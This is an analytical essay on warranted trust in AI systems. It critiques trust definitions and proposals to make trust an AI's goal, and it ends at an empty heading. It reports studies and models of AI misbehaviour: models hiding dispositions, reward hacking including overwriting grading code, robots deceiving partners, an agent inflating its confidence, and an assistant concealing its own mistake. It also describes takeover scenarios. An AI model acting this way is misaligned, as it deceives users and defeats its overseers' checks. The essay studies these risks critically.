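The paper's main example is a user who trusts an AI model because it has an attractive interface. Good interfaces and good models tend to go together because a company with a large budget can pay for both, but the interface does not make the predictions accurate. If someone secretly swapped the model for a worse one and left the interface unchanged, the user would trust it just as much, so his trust was unwarranted. If his trust had come from the model's record of correct predictions, a worse model would have produced a worse record and he would have trusted it less. The paper cites a 2018 study by Ghassemi and co-authors in which an interface could increase doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly increasing their accuracy.

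It follows that people can have unwarranted trust in a model that deserves it. If the handsome interface happens to sit on an excellent model, nothing will go wrong, but the café owner's trust is still unwarranted. The shop owner's three months of comparing entries make her trust warranted for ordinary domestic sales, because a worse assistant would have made errors that she would have caught. Her trust in its handling of foreign sales is unwarranted, because none came up in those months and she would have trusted the assistant just as much whether or not it could apply the rule. She was sensible in both cases, which shows that causal warrant is different from having good reasons.

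The café owner's reason for trusting matters even if his books are right. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence*, which builds on the work of Jacovi and colleagues, discusses a patient who follows a good doctor's advice only because the doctor is a remote friend of their sister-in-law, and another who trusts a sound medical AI because it is convenient. Both get the right drug, but a patient who trusts for such reasons is likely to trust a bad doctor or a bad system too. The paper sorts trust and distrust by whether the target deserves it and whether the reason is a good one, and finds more ways to go wrong than to go right. One of the less obvious mistakes is to trust an unreliable system with everything else after checking that a single recommendation agrees with the medical guidelines.

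One could defend the café owner by saying that polish is evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that eight in ten polished bookkeeping programs are accurate and only three in ten plain ones are. A buyer with no other information would be right to pick a polished one. Under the causal definition his trust is still unwarranted, which seems harsh on someone who has reasoned well. But his reasoning does have a real weakness, because he knows something about polished programs in general and nothing about this one. And once sellers notice that buyers go by polish, they will spend more on it, and the share of polished programs that are accurate will fall.

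Trust can be warranted even if the assistant's trustworthiness causes it only indirectly. If the shop owner relies on reviewers who test the assistant properly, a worse assistant would get worse reviews and she would trust it less. Trust based on the company's good name is harder to classify. Jacovi and colleagues treat it as trust between people, by proxy, and say that whether it is warranted is ill-defined. Their account therefore leaves out a lot of customers, since many people probably first try an assistant because they know the brand.

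### How much the definition lets through

The definition asks only whether trust would change, and does not ask by how much. Write k for the share of returns that the assistant gets right and τ for the owner's trust, both between 0 and 1, and suppose that

τ = 0.90 + 0.01k

If the assistant goes from perfect to useless, her trust falls from 0.91 to 0.90. It has changed, and so it passes.

The definition also doesn't require trust to move in the right direction. Suppose an assistant flags entries it is unsure about, and an update damages its ability to notice them. It flags fewer entries, the summary looks cleaner, and the owner trusts it more. Because a change in capability has changed her trust, her trust is warranted on a literal reading of the definition. Jacovi and colleagues almost certainly don't intend this result. Elsewhere in the paper they equate warranted trust with calibrated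 trust, and their proposed test for it uses the amount of change.

Trust can respond strongly to capability, and in the right direction, and still be at the wrong level. If τ = k + 0.2, an owner's trust rises and falls exactly with the assistant's accuracy but is always too high. She would trust an assistant that gets 70% of returns right as though it got 90% right. A better definition would require trust to follow capability closely and to be at about the right level.

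The definition also has a problem with timing. The shop owner checked the assistant's work for the first three months and then stopped. If the assistant had been worse then, she would trust it less now. But if an update breaks it tonight, she will trust it just as much tomorrow. Whether her trust is warranted depends on which of these changes counts, and the definition does not specify. This matters more for AI systems than for a hammer because companies update AI systems all the time.

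A user's trust can also depend only on the part of the contract that she can check. Suppose the contract is to file a correct tax return. The user can see whether the totals match her bank statements, but not whether each deduction is lawful. She will trust the assistant less if it starts getting the totals wrong, and the definition requires only that some change in capability would change her trust. Her trust could therefore count as warranted even if the assistant gets every total right but invents deductions.

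The natural repair is to split the contract into "the totals are right" and "the deductions are lawful". The owner's trust then counts as warranted for the first part but not the second, which is the right verdict. Jacovi and colleagues would presumably approve, since they want developers to state their contracts explicitly and treat trust as having many dimensions. But someone has to think of the hidden clauses beforehand, and the owner is badly placed to do so, because if she knew enough tax law to suspect the deductions, she might not need the assistant.

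### Being able to keep a contract

If trustworthiness is the capability to maintain a contract, then a locksmith and a burglar are both trustworthy to the contract "do not break in", because both are capable of never breaking into a house.

Jacovi and colleagues deliberately leave out willingness because they think a model's capabilities reflect whatever its developer intended. That is reasonable for a program that classifies X-rays, but less so for language models, which do not always do what they are able to do.

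Baines, Bostock and colleagues showed this in a September 2026 experiment, reported in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. Language models acted as dispatchers who choose which of five ships to send on a trading run, either by following a charter of seven rules or by taking the cheapest crew. The researchers first trained a model on about 190 million tokens (word fragments) of documents describing dispatchers who follow the charter. This step is called midtraining because it falls between a model's general training on text and its later training on particular tasks. They then trained it on 8,192 worked examples in which the charter and the profit motive led to the same choice. In later tests where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

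Then they repeated the training with one change. In 164 of the examples, or 2%, the answer marked correct was now the profitable choice, which broke the charter. The resulting model followed the charter 13% of the time. Yet in conversation, the two models knew the rules about equally well and said about equally often that they preferred following rules to making money. In a related experiment that used reinforcement learning, a model sometimes quoted phrases from the charter while it reasoned and then chose the profitable crew.

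The second model had the knowledge it needed to follow the charter but lacked the disposition. Anyone who decided how far to trust the two models by talking to them would have trusted them equally and been badly wrong about one of them.

On a more generous reading of "capable", a model is capable of maintaining a contract only if it would maintain it. This probably gives the better definition, in which an AI is trustworthy to C if it would keep C across the situations that C covers. The definition is still not circular, because it does not mention trust, but it is much harder to show that an AI meets it. A single correct return shows that the assistant can file one, but not what it would do in situations that nobody has tried.

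### Who writes the contract

The definition applies to any contract, including bad ones. If the owner wants to hide her cash sales and the assistant is good at hiding them, the assistant is trustworthy to that contract and her trust in it may be fully warranted. Similarly, a person can trust a friend to help conceal a murder. A developer who aims at warranted trust therefore still has to decide which contracts are worth keeping.

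Jacovi and colleagues suggest looking for them in the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI. Some of the requirements are fairly technical, such as accuracy, reproducibility and data protection. Others, such as avoiding unfair bias and fostering fundamental rights, are matters of value. The paper acknowledges this difficulty for fairness, which has several formal measures. Each captures a different aspect, and no system can satisfy them all. If the shop owner lets her assistant decide which customers may buy on credit, and its contract is to treat them fairly, somebody has to choose among the measures, and the definition of trust doesn't help with that choice.

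The problem is worst when the contract is broad. For a bookkeeping program, tax law defines "file a correct return" independently of trust. But if the contract for a general assistant is "act on good values", the assistant is trustworthy if it acts on good values, and trust in it is warranted if its acting on good values brings the trust about. This leaves open which values are good and who gets to pick them. The other targets on Gabriel's list, such as "do what the user intends" or "serve the user's interests", can also replace C, and each yields its own version of warranted trust. Warranted trust therefore takes one of the items on that list as given and adds a requirement about how people's attitudes should respond to it, rather than being a seventh item.

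The choice of contract also has practical effects when developers train models on it, as Anthropic does with its constitution. The general term for such a document is a model spec. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents discussing a model spec before the usual alignment training. They found that two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which spec the documents discussed. A user who sees only a model's later behaviour may not be able to tell which spec its values came from.

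Users also have implied contracts. The owner may assume, for example, that the assistant will keep her figures from the lender that her bookkeeping company works with. If the company never considered this, the assistant may not be able to keep that contract, and it is not obvious whose mistake this is. Jacovi and colleagues want developers to make contracts explicit partly to avoid such misunderstandings. They like the word "contract" because it implies an obligation on the developer. But the word also suggests that both parties negotiated the terms, which the owner did not do when she clicked "accept".

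### When trust produces trustworthiness

Trust sometimes comes before trustworthiness. Parents may trust a teenager with the house or the car even though they think the teenager might well abuse that trust, because they hope that being trusted will make the teenager more responsible. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust.

Trust can help cause the trustworthiness that warrants it. Parents hand over the car keys, and their teenager then drives carefully because of the responsibility that comes with being trusted. The trust is warranted only if the teenager turns out trustworthy, and the teenager turns out trustworthy only because of the trust. This circle is one of cause and effect, so it doesn't make the definitions circular. Similarly, a bank can pay its depositors only as long as most of them believe it can, but the word "solvent" still has a meaning.

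Philosophers disagree about whether therapeutic trust is really trust and whether it is rational. Pamela Hieronymi thinks that full trust involves believing that the other person is trustworthy, and that the usefulness of trusting is not evidence for that belief. The teenager might fairly complain that the parents do not really trust them. Victoria McGeer thinks that trust which goes beyond the evidence is the purer kind. It expresses hope, which can change how people see themselves and so make them live up to it. If they are likely to respond this way, the trust is rational because it has a good chance of being correct. Philip Pettit gives a less flattering explanation, which he calls the cunning of trust. Trusting people signals that one thinks well of them, and people like to be thought well of and behave accordingly. Paul Faulkner describes one kind of trust as a "bootstrapping attitude",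 because choosing to trust someone creates the reasons that justify it.

All of this depends on the trustee caring that someone trusts them. Chen (2021), in *Trust and Trust-Engineering in Artificial Intelligence Research*, proposes building a substitute for this concern into AI. In Chen's example, lenders and informed third parties, such as economists and government agencies, would rate a credit-scoring system, much as people review restaurants. Ratings from well-regarded raters could count for more. The combined score would form part of the system's reward, and reinforcement learning would lead it towards behaviour that keeps the score high. Alternatively, the system could observe a trustworthy human credit scorer and infer what reward she seems to be pursuing. Chen prefers both methods to designing machines with trustworthy-looking faces, which would also raise trust but wouldn't make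 the machines more trustworthy.

The restaurant reviews seem likely to go wrong in the same way as the faces, only more slowly. Pettit's mechanism works among people when the easiest way to keep others' good opinion is to deserve it, which is roughly true in a small town where everyone eventually finds out how others behave. It isn't true for a system that can raise its score without doing the work. Chen mentions in a footnote that an AI might exploit loopholes in its reward, and replies that this is a problem for all of AI research. That is true, but a reward based on other people's opinions has more loopholes than most.

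### Two levels of trust that both fit the facts

Trust can also improve an AI's performance regardless of the AI's character. People give more access to a system they trust, and it may do better work with more access.

Suppose the shop owner's trust τ is the probability she assigns to the assistant getting the next batch of entries right. If τ is at least 0.6, she gives it full access to her records. Otherwise it has to work from a few scanned invoices. With full access it is right 90% of the time, and without it 40% of the time. Its accuracy q therefore depends on her trust:

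- q = 0.9 if τ ≥ 0.6
- q = 0.4 if τ < 0.6

Her trust is accurate when τ = q, which happens at only two levels. If she trusts it at 0.9, it gets full access and is right 90% of the time. If she trusts it at 0.4, it gets only the invoices and is right 40% of the time. At 0.7, for example, it would have full access and be right more often than she expects.

The level she ends up at depends on where she starts. Suppose that each month she moves her trust halfway towards the accuracy she has just observed. If she starts at 0.65, her trust goes to 0.775, then to about 0.84, and on towards 0.9. If she starts at 0.55, it goes to 0.475, then to about 0.44, and on towards 0.4. Her neighbour could buy the same assistant, start with slightly more trust, and conclude a year later that it is excellent, while she concludes that it is worse than guessing, and both would have records that support their conclusions.

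The relation between trust and trustworthiness is coherent here, but it doesn't give the developer an aim. An instruction to make the owner's trust match the assistant's performance is satisfied whether both are 0.4 or both are 0.9. Choosing between these levels requires considering what the owner gains and loses. Suppose a correct batch saves her $100 and a wrong one costs her $150. At 0.9, she gains an average of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 150 = $75 per batch. At 0.4, she loses an average of $50 per batch and would be better off doing the books herself. But full access also exposes her records. If the expected cost of a leak or misuse exceeds $75 per batch, she loses money at 0.9 too, however accurate her trust is.

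Another problem with the low level is that it can hide improvements in the assistant. Suppose the developer improves the assistant so that it would be right 99% of the time with full access. The distrustful owner sees no difference, because her assistant never gets full access. At the high level, a fairly small failure can have a large effect. If an update lowers the accuracy with full access to 55%, the owner's trust will eventually drop below 0.6, she will take the records away, and the accuracy will fall further, to 40%.

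A trial would be a better way out of the low level than the leap of faith parents take with a teenager. She can give the assistant complete records for one quarter that her old accountant has already closed, and compare the results. She would learn that it is right 90% of the time with full access, whatever she feels about it. In the terms of Jacovi and colleagues, there are two contracts with different contexts, "correct with full records" and "correct with invoices only". The assistant's ability to keep each contract is fixed, so the definition of trustworthiness is no longer circular, and she only has to decide how much access to give. This solution works because her trust affects only the access. If trusting the assistant changed the assistant itself, for instance through further training, there would be no fixed ability for a trial to measure.

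### Supertrust

James Mazzu thinks humanity as a whole is stuck at the low level. In *Supertrust* (2024), he argues that trying to keep permanent control of AI will produce the danger it is meant to prevent. He reasons, roughly, that people cannot control a superintelligence (an AI vastly more intelligent than they are), and that their plans to control it and their fear of failing fill the text on which AI models train. Models therefore absorb a pattern of distrust between humans and AI at the earliest stage, as something like an instinct. He thinks later training cannot be relied on to override that instinct in a system clever enough to get around it. A superintelligence would then regard humanity as a threat and might act accordingly.

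He proposes instead to build in mutual trust from the start, modelled on families. A model's early training would present humanity as the mother of superintelligence in the evolution of intelligence. It would aim to teach a general ability to judge right and wrong, since particular values change over time. Humans would still impose controls, but they would honestly intend them to be temporary, as a parent's are.

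The evidence in the paper is thin. Mazzu put the same three questions to three models, 1,000 times each, and asked for one-word answers. The questions were how humans will probably intend to act towards a future superintelligence, what its instinctive response to that would be if it had instincts, and what it would then probably do. The models mostly answered that humans would try to control it, then gave answers such as distrust, fear, resistance and domination. But the second question asks for a reaction to the first answer, and the third asks for an action based on both, so one negative answer leads to the next. The models' predictions about an imaginary being also don't show how the models themselves would behave. Mazzu acknowledges that the experiment is only an illustration and rests his case on the argument.

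That argument relies heavily on the comparison with families. Human children inherit a tendency to bond with their parents, which AI models lack. Mazzu accepts this and concludes that developers must build the tendency in deliberately, but then the success of families is weak evidence that they can. The plan also brings back the original circularity. Parents relax their controls when the child has shown that it can be trusted, so somebody must decide what a superintelligence would have to do to show that. The answer can't just be that people have come to trust it. The shop owner can take her records back if the trial goes badly, whereas people who gave up control of a superintelligence might be unable to regain it.

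### Whether text about bad AI makes AI worse

One of Mazzu's premises is that models pick up lasting dispositions from what people write about AI. This can be tested experimentally, and several groups have tested something close to it since 2025.

In an early Anthropic study, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues wrote synthetic documents about a Claude that often engages in reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way that defeats the task's purpose. The documents discussed this behaviour without demonstrating it. In the largest model, training on them raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, while training on documents about a Claude that never reward hacks lowered it to 3.5%. When the researchers added realistic later training to a smaller model, the worst effects, including attempts to overwrite the code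 that graded the model's work, mostly went away. Some milder effects remained, such as slightly more flattery of users' political views under some training methods. The researchers presented the results as preliminary.

In a larger experiment, *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and tested them on thousands of short scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. The ordinary model chose the misaligned option 45% of the time. Adding documents about misaligned AI, which made up about 1% of the training text, raised this to 51%. Adding the same amount about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9%. The researchers had written the documents around those same scenarios, so they also tested the models on questions the documents did not cover. On these, the models chose the misaligned option 40% of the time with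 or without the documents about misaligned AI, and 6% of the time with the documents about well-behaved AI.

The good examples still helped after the models were later trained as assistants. The model trained on extra material about misaligned AI now chose misaligned options less often than the ordinary model, the opposite of what Mazzu's argument would imply.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a trial of the same documents on a more capable model, about the size of its o4-mini. The company added reasoning training afterwards but left out safety training to isolate the effect. On the original questions, the version trained on good documents still did best and the version trained on bad documents did worst, as expected, but the gaps between them and the version trained on neither were smaller. On a varied set of chat tests, the good-document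 and bad-document versions did not differ consistently, and both did at least as well as the version trained on neither. On tests where the model acted as an agent, all three averaged about the same. The researchers had no firm explanation, but suggested that training on any text about alignment may make the subject more salient to the model, so that it later learns good behaviour more readily.

The experiment with the trading ships supports the same conclusion. If a few conflicting examples can undo that much reading, then reading gives a model only a weak kind of instinct. Baines and colleagues also found that models generalised poorly to rules they had only read about. When the later examples covered five of the charter's seven rules, the best model followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had never read the charter. Li and colleagues are more optimistic,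 reporting that training on documents about a model spec substantially reduced the harm their models did when acting as agents. However, their method follows the reading with alignment training, and the reading mainly affects what the model learns from that training.

Mazzu could reply that none of these models is a superintelligence, and that instincts might become harder to override as models get smarter. That is possible, although OpenAI found smaller effects in its more capable model. A better reply is that these experiments varied how the AI in the documents behaved, whereas his argument is about how humans intend to treat AI. Testing that would require training one model on text in which people plan to control AI forever and another on text in which they plan to give up control eventually, then comparing how the two models behave.

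## Making trust itself the AI's goal

Mazzu wants developers to build mutual trust into an AI from the start, but half of mutual trust is people's trust in the AI, and training changes only the AI. Aligning a system "with trust" therefore looks like a category mistake, though not the one critics see in trusting a machine at all.

The same reasoning would rule out plenty of ordinary aims. Someone who writes the manual for a bread oven wants its readers to understand it. She controls only the text, not what readers understand, but the aim is clear enough to guide her. She tries a draft on people who have never baked and rewrites the page where they went wrong. AI researchers have aims like this too. Jha and colleagues point out that people who worry about AI's social effects think more than the model needs to be aligned. They may call a recommender system misaligned because it damages social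 cohesion, even if it gets clicks exactly as its designers wanted.

So the objection fails, but aims of this kind do leave more than one way to succeed. The manual's author can improve the text, add a video, or hold a class for the readers. If her employer pays her according to how many readers say they understood, she can also leave out the difficult chapter. With the bookkeeping assistant, there are three things that somebody could change:

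- **The AI's dispositions.** The assistant can learn the foreign-sales rule or stop inventing deductions.
- **The evidence people have.** Its one-page summary can list the doubtful entries or omit them.
- **People's judgement.** The owner can learn which entries deserve a second look, or the assistant can persuade her that looking is a waste of time.

*Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) describes research that similarly divides the factors that shape trust into the AI, the user and the context in which they meet. Training gives a developer direct control of only the AI's dispositions. An AI that pursues people's trust as its own goal can act on all three factors, and it can usually gain trust more easily by leaving a line out of a summary than by learning tax law.

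People can also come to trust an AI more than it warrants without anyone intending it. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), people helped personalise AI agents meant to represent their preferences. Several said it mattered that the agent served their interests and not, for example, an energy supplier's. Participants endorsed the agents' views as their own even when the agents clearly expressed them differently than they did. Yet the developers' training choices still guided the agents in important ways. Taking part seems to have raised people's trust by more than it improved the agents.

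### The trust-maximizer

The most literal proposal for making trust an AI's goal came from the AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small teams try out research ideas. Two participants asked what would happen if a very capable AI aimed to maximise the total trust that adult humans place in it over time. They called such an AI a trust-maximizer.

Those who proposed making trust an AI's goal acknowledged that such an AI might lie to gain it. They argued that one discovered lie can destroy trust that took years to build, while an honest AI has nothing to hide and can stay trusted indefinitely. In their view, people deceive each other all the time because people usually need trust only for a while, as a politician does until the election or a swindler until the money arrives. An AI that valued trust for its own sake would always care about losing it. It might even work to reduce corruption and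 improve education, since honest parties do better where lies are exposed.

Research on risk gives the premise some support. In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, Slovic blamed bitter conflicts over risk management partly on social and technological changes that systematically destroy trust. The asymmetry principle is the claim that bad news lowers trust more than good news raises it. But *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) tested this principle in two surveys about nuclear power and food, and found evidence that people's initial trust in the industry mattered as well as whether the news was good or bad.

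The proposers did not think their AI would be safe. They had no definition of trust that a machine could use, and they thought an AI might one day lie too well to be caught. An honest trust-maximizer might also lose to a dishonest rival, which could win trust faster and use the resources that came with it. To prevent this, it might stop anyone from building such rivals and end up running the world, though perhaps with most people's approval. Even an honest AI might imprison the present generation to prevent a war, if it expected the much larger number of people in the future to be grateful. Discounting future trust would discourage that, but it would also make quick deception more attractive.

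They even had trouble specifying what "it" referred to, because an AI might consist of many loosely connected systems or make copies of itself. They suggested attaching the trust to a brand, but then the AI could buy products that people already trusted and put its own brand on them.

Several readers who discussed the proposal online said that an AI would start gaming the measure of trust as soon as it could. Surveys are easy to game, since people will give the desired answer if they are bribed or threatened. The proposers suggested combining several indicators, including how often people use the AI and follow its advice. They also argued that trust is less vulnerable to gaming than most goals, because cheating would undermine genuine trust. One critic replied that this skipped the interesting part, which was to define trust so that trust gained by cheating doesn't count. The proposers agreed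 that they had left out the hard part because they had no solution to it.

Another reader worried that the AI would push trust as high as possible and then freeze it there, for instance by killing everyone. If distrust is measured as the share of people who decline the AI's advice, it can never rise again once there are no people. The proposers answered that they meant the sum of trust over time, which stops growing when everyone is dead, so the AI would have a reason to keep people alive and even to increase their number. That answers the objection for an ideal maximiser, but the reader had in mind an imperfect one that settles into the first strategy that seems to work, as some game-playing programs have learned to pause the game and never resume it. The proposers accepted that this could happen.

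The remaining objection was that exposure may do a liar very little harm, because supporters often stand by a leader who has lied to them. Swire‐Thompson, Ecker and colleagues (2019), in *They Might Be a Liar But They’re My Liar*, tested something close to this by showing Americans true and false statements from politicians, followed by fact-checks. When there were as many true statements as false ones, people stopped believing the false ones but felt no worse about the politician. When false statements clearly outnumbered true ones, people's feelings toward the politician cooled by an extremely small amount.

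The proposers replied that supporters may not trust what such a leader says, only that he is on their side. This distinction is fair, and it resembles the one between competence trust and alignment trust, but it doesn't help the proposal much. An AI aiming for a high total of trust could settle for making people feel that it was on their side, and then lying to them wouldn't lower the total.

### When honesty pays

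Whether honesty wins in the long run depends on a few quantities, which a small model can make explicit. The numbers are invented. Trust runs from 0 to 1, and time runs in months. An honest AI starts with no trust and each month closes a fraction a of the gap to full trust, so that in month t its trust is

1 − (1 − a)^t

A deceptive AI has trust D from the start. Each month there is a probability q that people expose it, and after that its trust is zero for good. Trust t months ahead counts for γ^t as much as trust now, where γ is the discount factor. Adding up all the months gives

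- honesty = 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − a))
- deception = D/(1 − γ(1 − q))

If γ is 0.95, a is 0.1 and D is 0.9, honesty is worth 20 − 6.9, or about 13.1. Deception is worth about 9.2 if q is 0.05, well below honesty, but about 15.1 if q is 0.01. The two are equal when q is just under 0.02, which means that a liar who can expect to last more than about four years does better than an honest AI. The honest AI needs 22 months to reach the level of trust at which the liar began.

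The argument for honesty therefore gets weaker as the AI gets harder to catch, which presumably happens as it becomes more capable. The AI can also deliberately lower q by controlling what evidence people see. A trust-maximizer would have a motive to help people uncover lies, as the proposers hoped, only if it had already settled on honesty.

Other assumptions matter too. The table changes one at a time:

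| Version of the model | Value of honesty | Deception wins if the monthly chance of exposure is |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 13.1 | below 2% |
| Less patient AI (γ = 0.90) | 4.7 | below 10% |
| More patient AI (γ = 0.99) | 90.8 | never low enough |
| Honest AI starts with trust of 0.8 | 18.6 | never low enough |
| Exposed liar can start again from zero as an honest AI | 13.1 | anything at all |

The two rows where deception never wins depend on assuming that a liar's trust stays at 0.9 while an honest AI's approaches 1. If the liar had full trust from the start, deception would win in those rows too, but only when the monthly chance of exposure is below about 0.1% for the patient AI and 0.4% for the one that starts with trust of 0.8.

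The last row is the most damaging to the proposal. If people treat an exposed liar as they would treat a stranger, the liar enjoys high trust for a while and then starts building trust honestly, only a little later than an honest AI would. With these numbers, even a liar certain to be exposed after one month finishes ahead, at 13.3 against 13.1 for the honest AI. So honesty wins only if exposure does the liar lasting harm, which a company could avoid by withdrawing a disgraced assistant and selling the next version under a new name.

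How much trust an AI loses when it is caught misleading people seems to vary. Among people surveyed for *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% said their trust had not changed after they encountered hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, while 20% reported a minor decrease and 31% a significant loss. People may judge manipulation more harshly than such errors. In the experiment reported in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), people warned by an interface about an AI agent's manipulation rated their trust in its good intentions at 3.5 on average, against 5.0 for people who got no warning. In both groups, trust in AI as a whole had fallen by the time the researchers had explained the agent's real incentive, so honest AIs may lose trust because other AIs lie.

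In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with an advisor. In the first experiment, the advisor was a language model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a chosen answer, right or wrong. People learned the correct answer after each conversation, yet a model that had been wrong in all four earlier conversations still persuaded 61% of them on the fifth question. In experiments without this feedback, an always-wrong model persuaded people 48% of the time, if anything more often than an always-right model, which persuaded them 38% of the time.

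Trust in these experiments tended to be high in the early conversations and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. In the model, an honest AI that starts with high trust has little to gain by lying, as the row with a starting trust of 0.8 shows. But q may be close to zero without feedback, which the researchers note is often late or absent in real life. People also struggled to tell lies from mistakes. They rated the always-wrong AI about as likely to have made errors (5.7 out of 7) as to have followed instructions to mislead them (5.9), so even when people catch an AI's lie, they might take it for an honest mistake.

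A single hidden mistake may be a greater worry than a lifetime of deception. Suppose the assistant has been honest for years, the shop owner's trust in it is 0.95, and it discovers that it misapplied the foreign-sales rule in last year's return. If it tells her, her trust drops to 0.5 and recovers at the usual rate. With a discount factor of 0.95, her future trust then has a discounted total of about 16.6. If it keeps quiet, her trust goes on rising unless she finds out, when it falls to zero for good. Keeping quiet gives the higher total whenever her monthly chance of finding out is below about 1%, so an AI that cares about her trust above all would have reason to hide a mistake she needs to know about.

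### Agents that gain from trust

Researchers have built small versions of a trust-maximizer. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, studied a robot that works with a human partner to clear three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. The partner can step in whenever the robot reaches for something. The researchers used the reactions of 222 people recruited online to model how trust rises and falls, and with that model they simulated a robot that would probably break the glass.

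A robot programmed to maximise trust reached for the glass first. People trust the robot least at the beginning, so that is when they are most likely to step in and never see it fail. If they did let it try and it failed, they would lose less trust than if it failed later. The robot chose only the order of its tasks; it did not get better at handling glasses, and it did not lie.

The robot programmed to maximise the team's performance reached for the can first, to test how much its partner trusted it. If the partner let it carry on, it dropped the bottles on purpose, so that the partner would lose confidence and step in when the robot reached for the glass. Deceiving the partner about the bottles gave the team a better average score over 10,000 simulated runs, −1.36 compared with −1.65 for the trust-maximising robot.

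Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, found another kind of manipulation in a simulated search of a town for threats. When the robot assumed that a distrustful partner would do the opposite of what it recommended, it deliberately recommended the wrong action, even though its goal did not include trust. The researchers added a bonus for actions that raised trust, large at first and smaller later, which discouraged this manipulation with little loss of performance. *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) gives a form of bonus with a provable limit on that loss. These bonuses keep the pursuit of trust secondary to the task rather than making trust the goal.

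Language models have a similar incentive when they gain from people's reliance. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models a user who can do a task herself at some cost or pay an AI agent a smaller fee to attempt it. The agent knows its chance of success and reports high or low confidence. The user then decides whether to hire it, and she finds out how well it does only if she hires it. She can't tell whether the agent always reports truthfully or reports whatever will earn it the most fees over two rounds.

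The researchers prove that the fee-seeking agents never report honestly in equilibrium, where neither side would gain by changing its behavior. If the user believed every report, she would blame a failure on bad luck, so the agent could claim high confidence in a hopeless task without hurting its reputation for honesty. When the agent cares little enough about the second round, exaggeration becomes its only best response. An agent may also understate its confidence to avoid a test it expects to fail, but only if the user thinks fewer than half of agents are honest.

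They then put a language model in the agent's role and told it its true chance of success on each task. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks that it would probably fail. The researchers calculated that this kind of reporting destroyed 68% of what the user could have gained from delegating. Most of that loss (71%) came from information missing from the reports, so a more suspicious user could not have recovered it. The agent's reward here is very close to how often people use the AI, which is one of the trust indicators that the trust-maximizer's proposers suggested.

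### Three repairs

The simplest repair is to make honesty a rule, so that the AI maximises trust but may never deceive. The proposers mention this option, provided that somebody can define "honest". A ban on false statements would not be enough. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that selective disclosure can change people's decisions even when every disclosed fact is true. The robot that reached for the glass first would satisfy this ban, as would a tax summary that gives the correct total but omits the doubtful deductions. A stricter rule would require the assistant to volunteer whatever the owner would want to know. That would be a good rule, but most of the protection against deception would then come from the rule, while the goal would still reward the assistant for finding exceptions to it.

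The proposers' other idea was to rule out fake trust by definition. Trust would count only if it came from clear-minded adults and the AI had not obtained it with drugs, hypnosis or force. This list covers methods people have already thought of, but it would miss others, such as inviting users to help design their own agents, which sounds admirable and may still produce too much trust. To exclude every improper method, the definition would have to specify what proper trust is, presumably trust that follows from good evidence about a trustworthy AI.

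That leads to replacing trust with warranted trust. Since trust and trustworthiness can match at a low level as well as at a high one, the AI also needs a reason to raise both. Write τ for the owner's trust and k for the assistant's trustworthiness, each between 0 and 1. One possible reward is

min(τ, k) − max(0, τ − k)

The first part counts trust only up to the level the assistant deserves, and the second subtracts any excess. If k is 0.7 and τ is 0.9, the reward is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. Warning the owner, so that her trust falls to 0.7, raises the reward to 0.7. Improving the assistant until k is 0.9 raises the reward to 0.9, provided her trust is also 0.9. Unlike the original goal, this one favours an assistant that admits its limits and then overcomes them.

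It is an improvement, but it needs a figure for k that the AI cannot influence, and finding one is a separate problem. The AI might also change the standard behind the figure, because, as Benk and Sokol (2026) point out in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, an AI can alter the beliefs, preferences or goals a user relies on to judge whether it is trustworthy. The shop owner may at first want an accurate return. If a year of cheerful summaries teaches her to care only about the size of the bill, an assistant that is good at reducing bills becomes more trustworthy by her standard without having improved.

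Deception can also produce accurate trust, as it did with the robot that dropped the bottles. Its partner ended up with suitably low trust in its handling of the glass. That trust even passes the causal test of Jacovi and colleagues, because the robot's actual ability caused it. A robot that was good with glasses would have had no reason to stage the failures, and its partner would have trusted it more. Anyone who objects to being deceived like this wants their trust to be based on honest evidence as well as accurate, and the goal would have to include both.

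### Whose goal it is

All of these repairs assume that the AI itself pursues trust. But a developer can want people to have warranted trust in an assistant without giving the assistant that goal. Similarly, a hospital can want patients to trust its surgeons for good reason while the surgeons focus on the operation. A surgeon whose main concern was the patient's trust would be tempted to avoid difficult cases and play down complications.

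Under this division of labour, the assistant aims to keep the books accurate and make sure the owner knows what she needs to know. It tells her about a doubtful deduction because she might have to pay a penalty, whether doing so raises or lowers her trust. Since trust is not one of its aims, it no longer has a motive to manage the evidence about itself. The developer handles the rest by fixing the assistant's faults, paying for outside tests and publishing the results. Teaching customers what to check is probably also the developer's job, although an assistant can help if it has no stake in how much they check.

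Moving the goal of being trusted from the AI to the developer still leaves the developer with a conflict of interest. Like the agent in the confidence game, a company earns its fee when customers rely on its product, and it can choose which test results to publish. But existing institutions can at least deal with a company's conflict of interest, because its conduct is easier to inspect than the goals of a neural network, and courts and regulators have long experience with companies that mislead their customers.

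An assistant can also come to pursue trust without anyone intending it. If training rewards answers that people like, it may also reward a tendency to win their confidence, whatever goal the developer wrote down. The developer would then have to look for that tendency in the assistant's behavior, for instance by checking whether it reports its mistakes just as readily when the owner is unlikely to find them.

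## Measuring whether people's trust matches a system's trustworthiness

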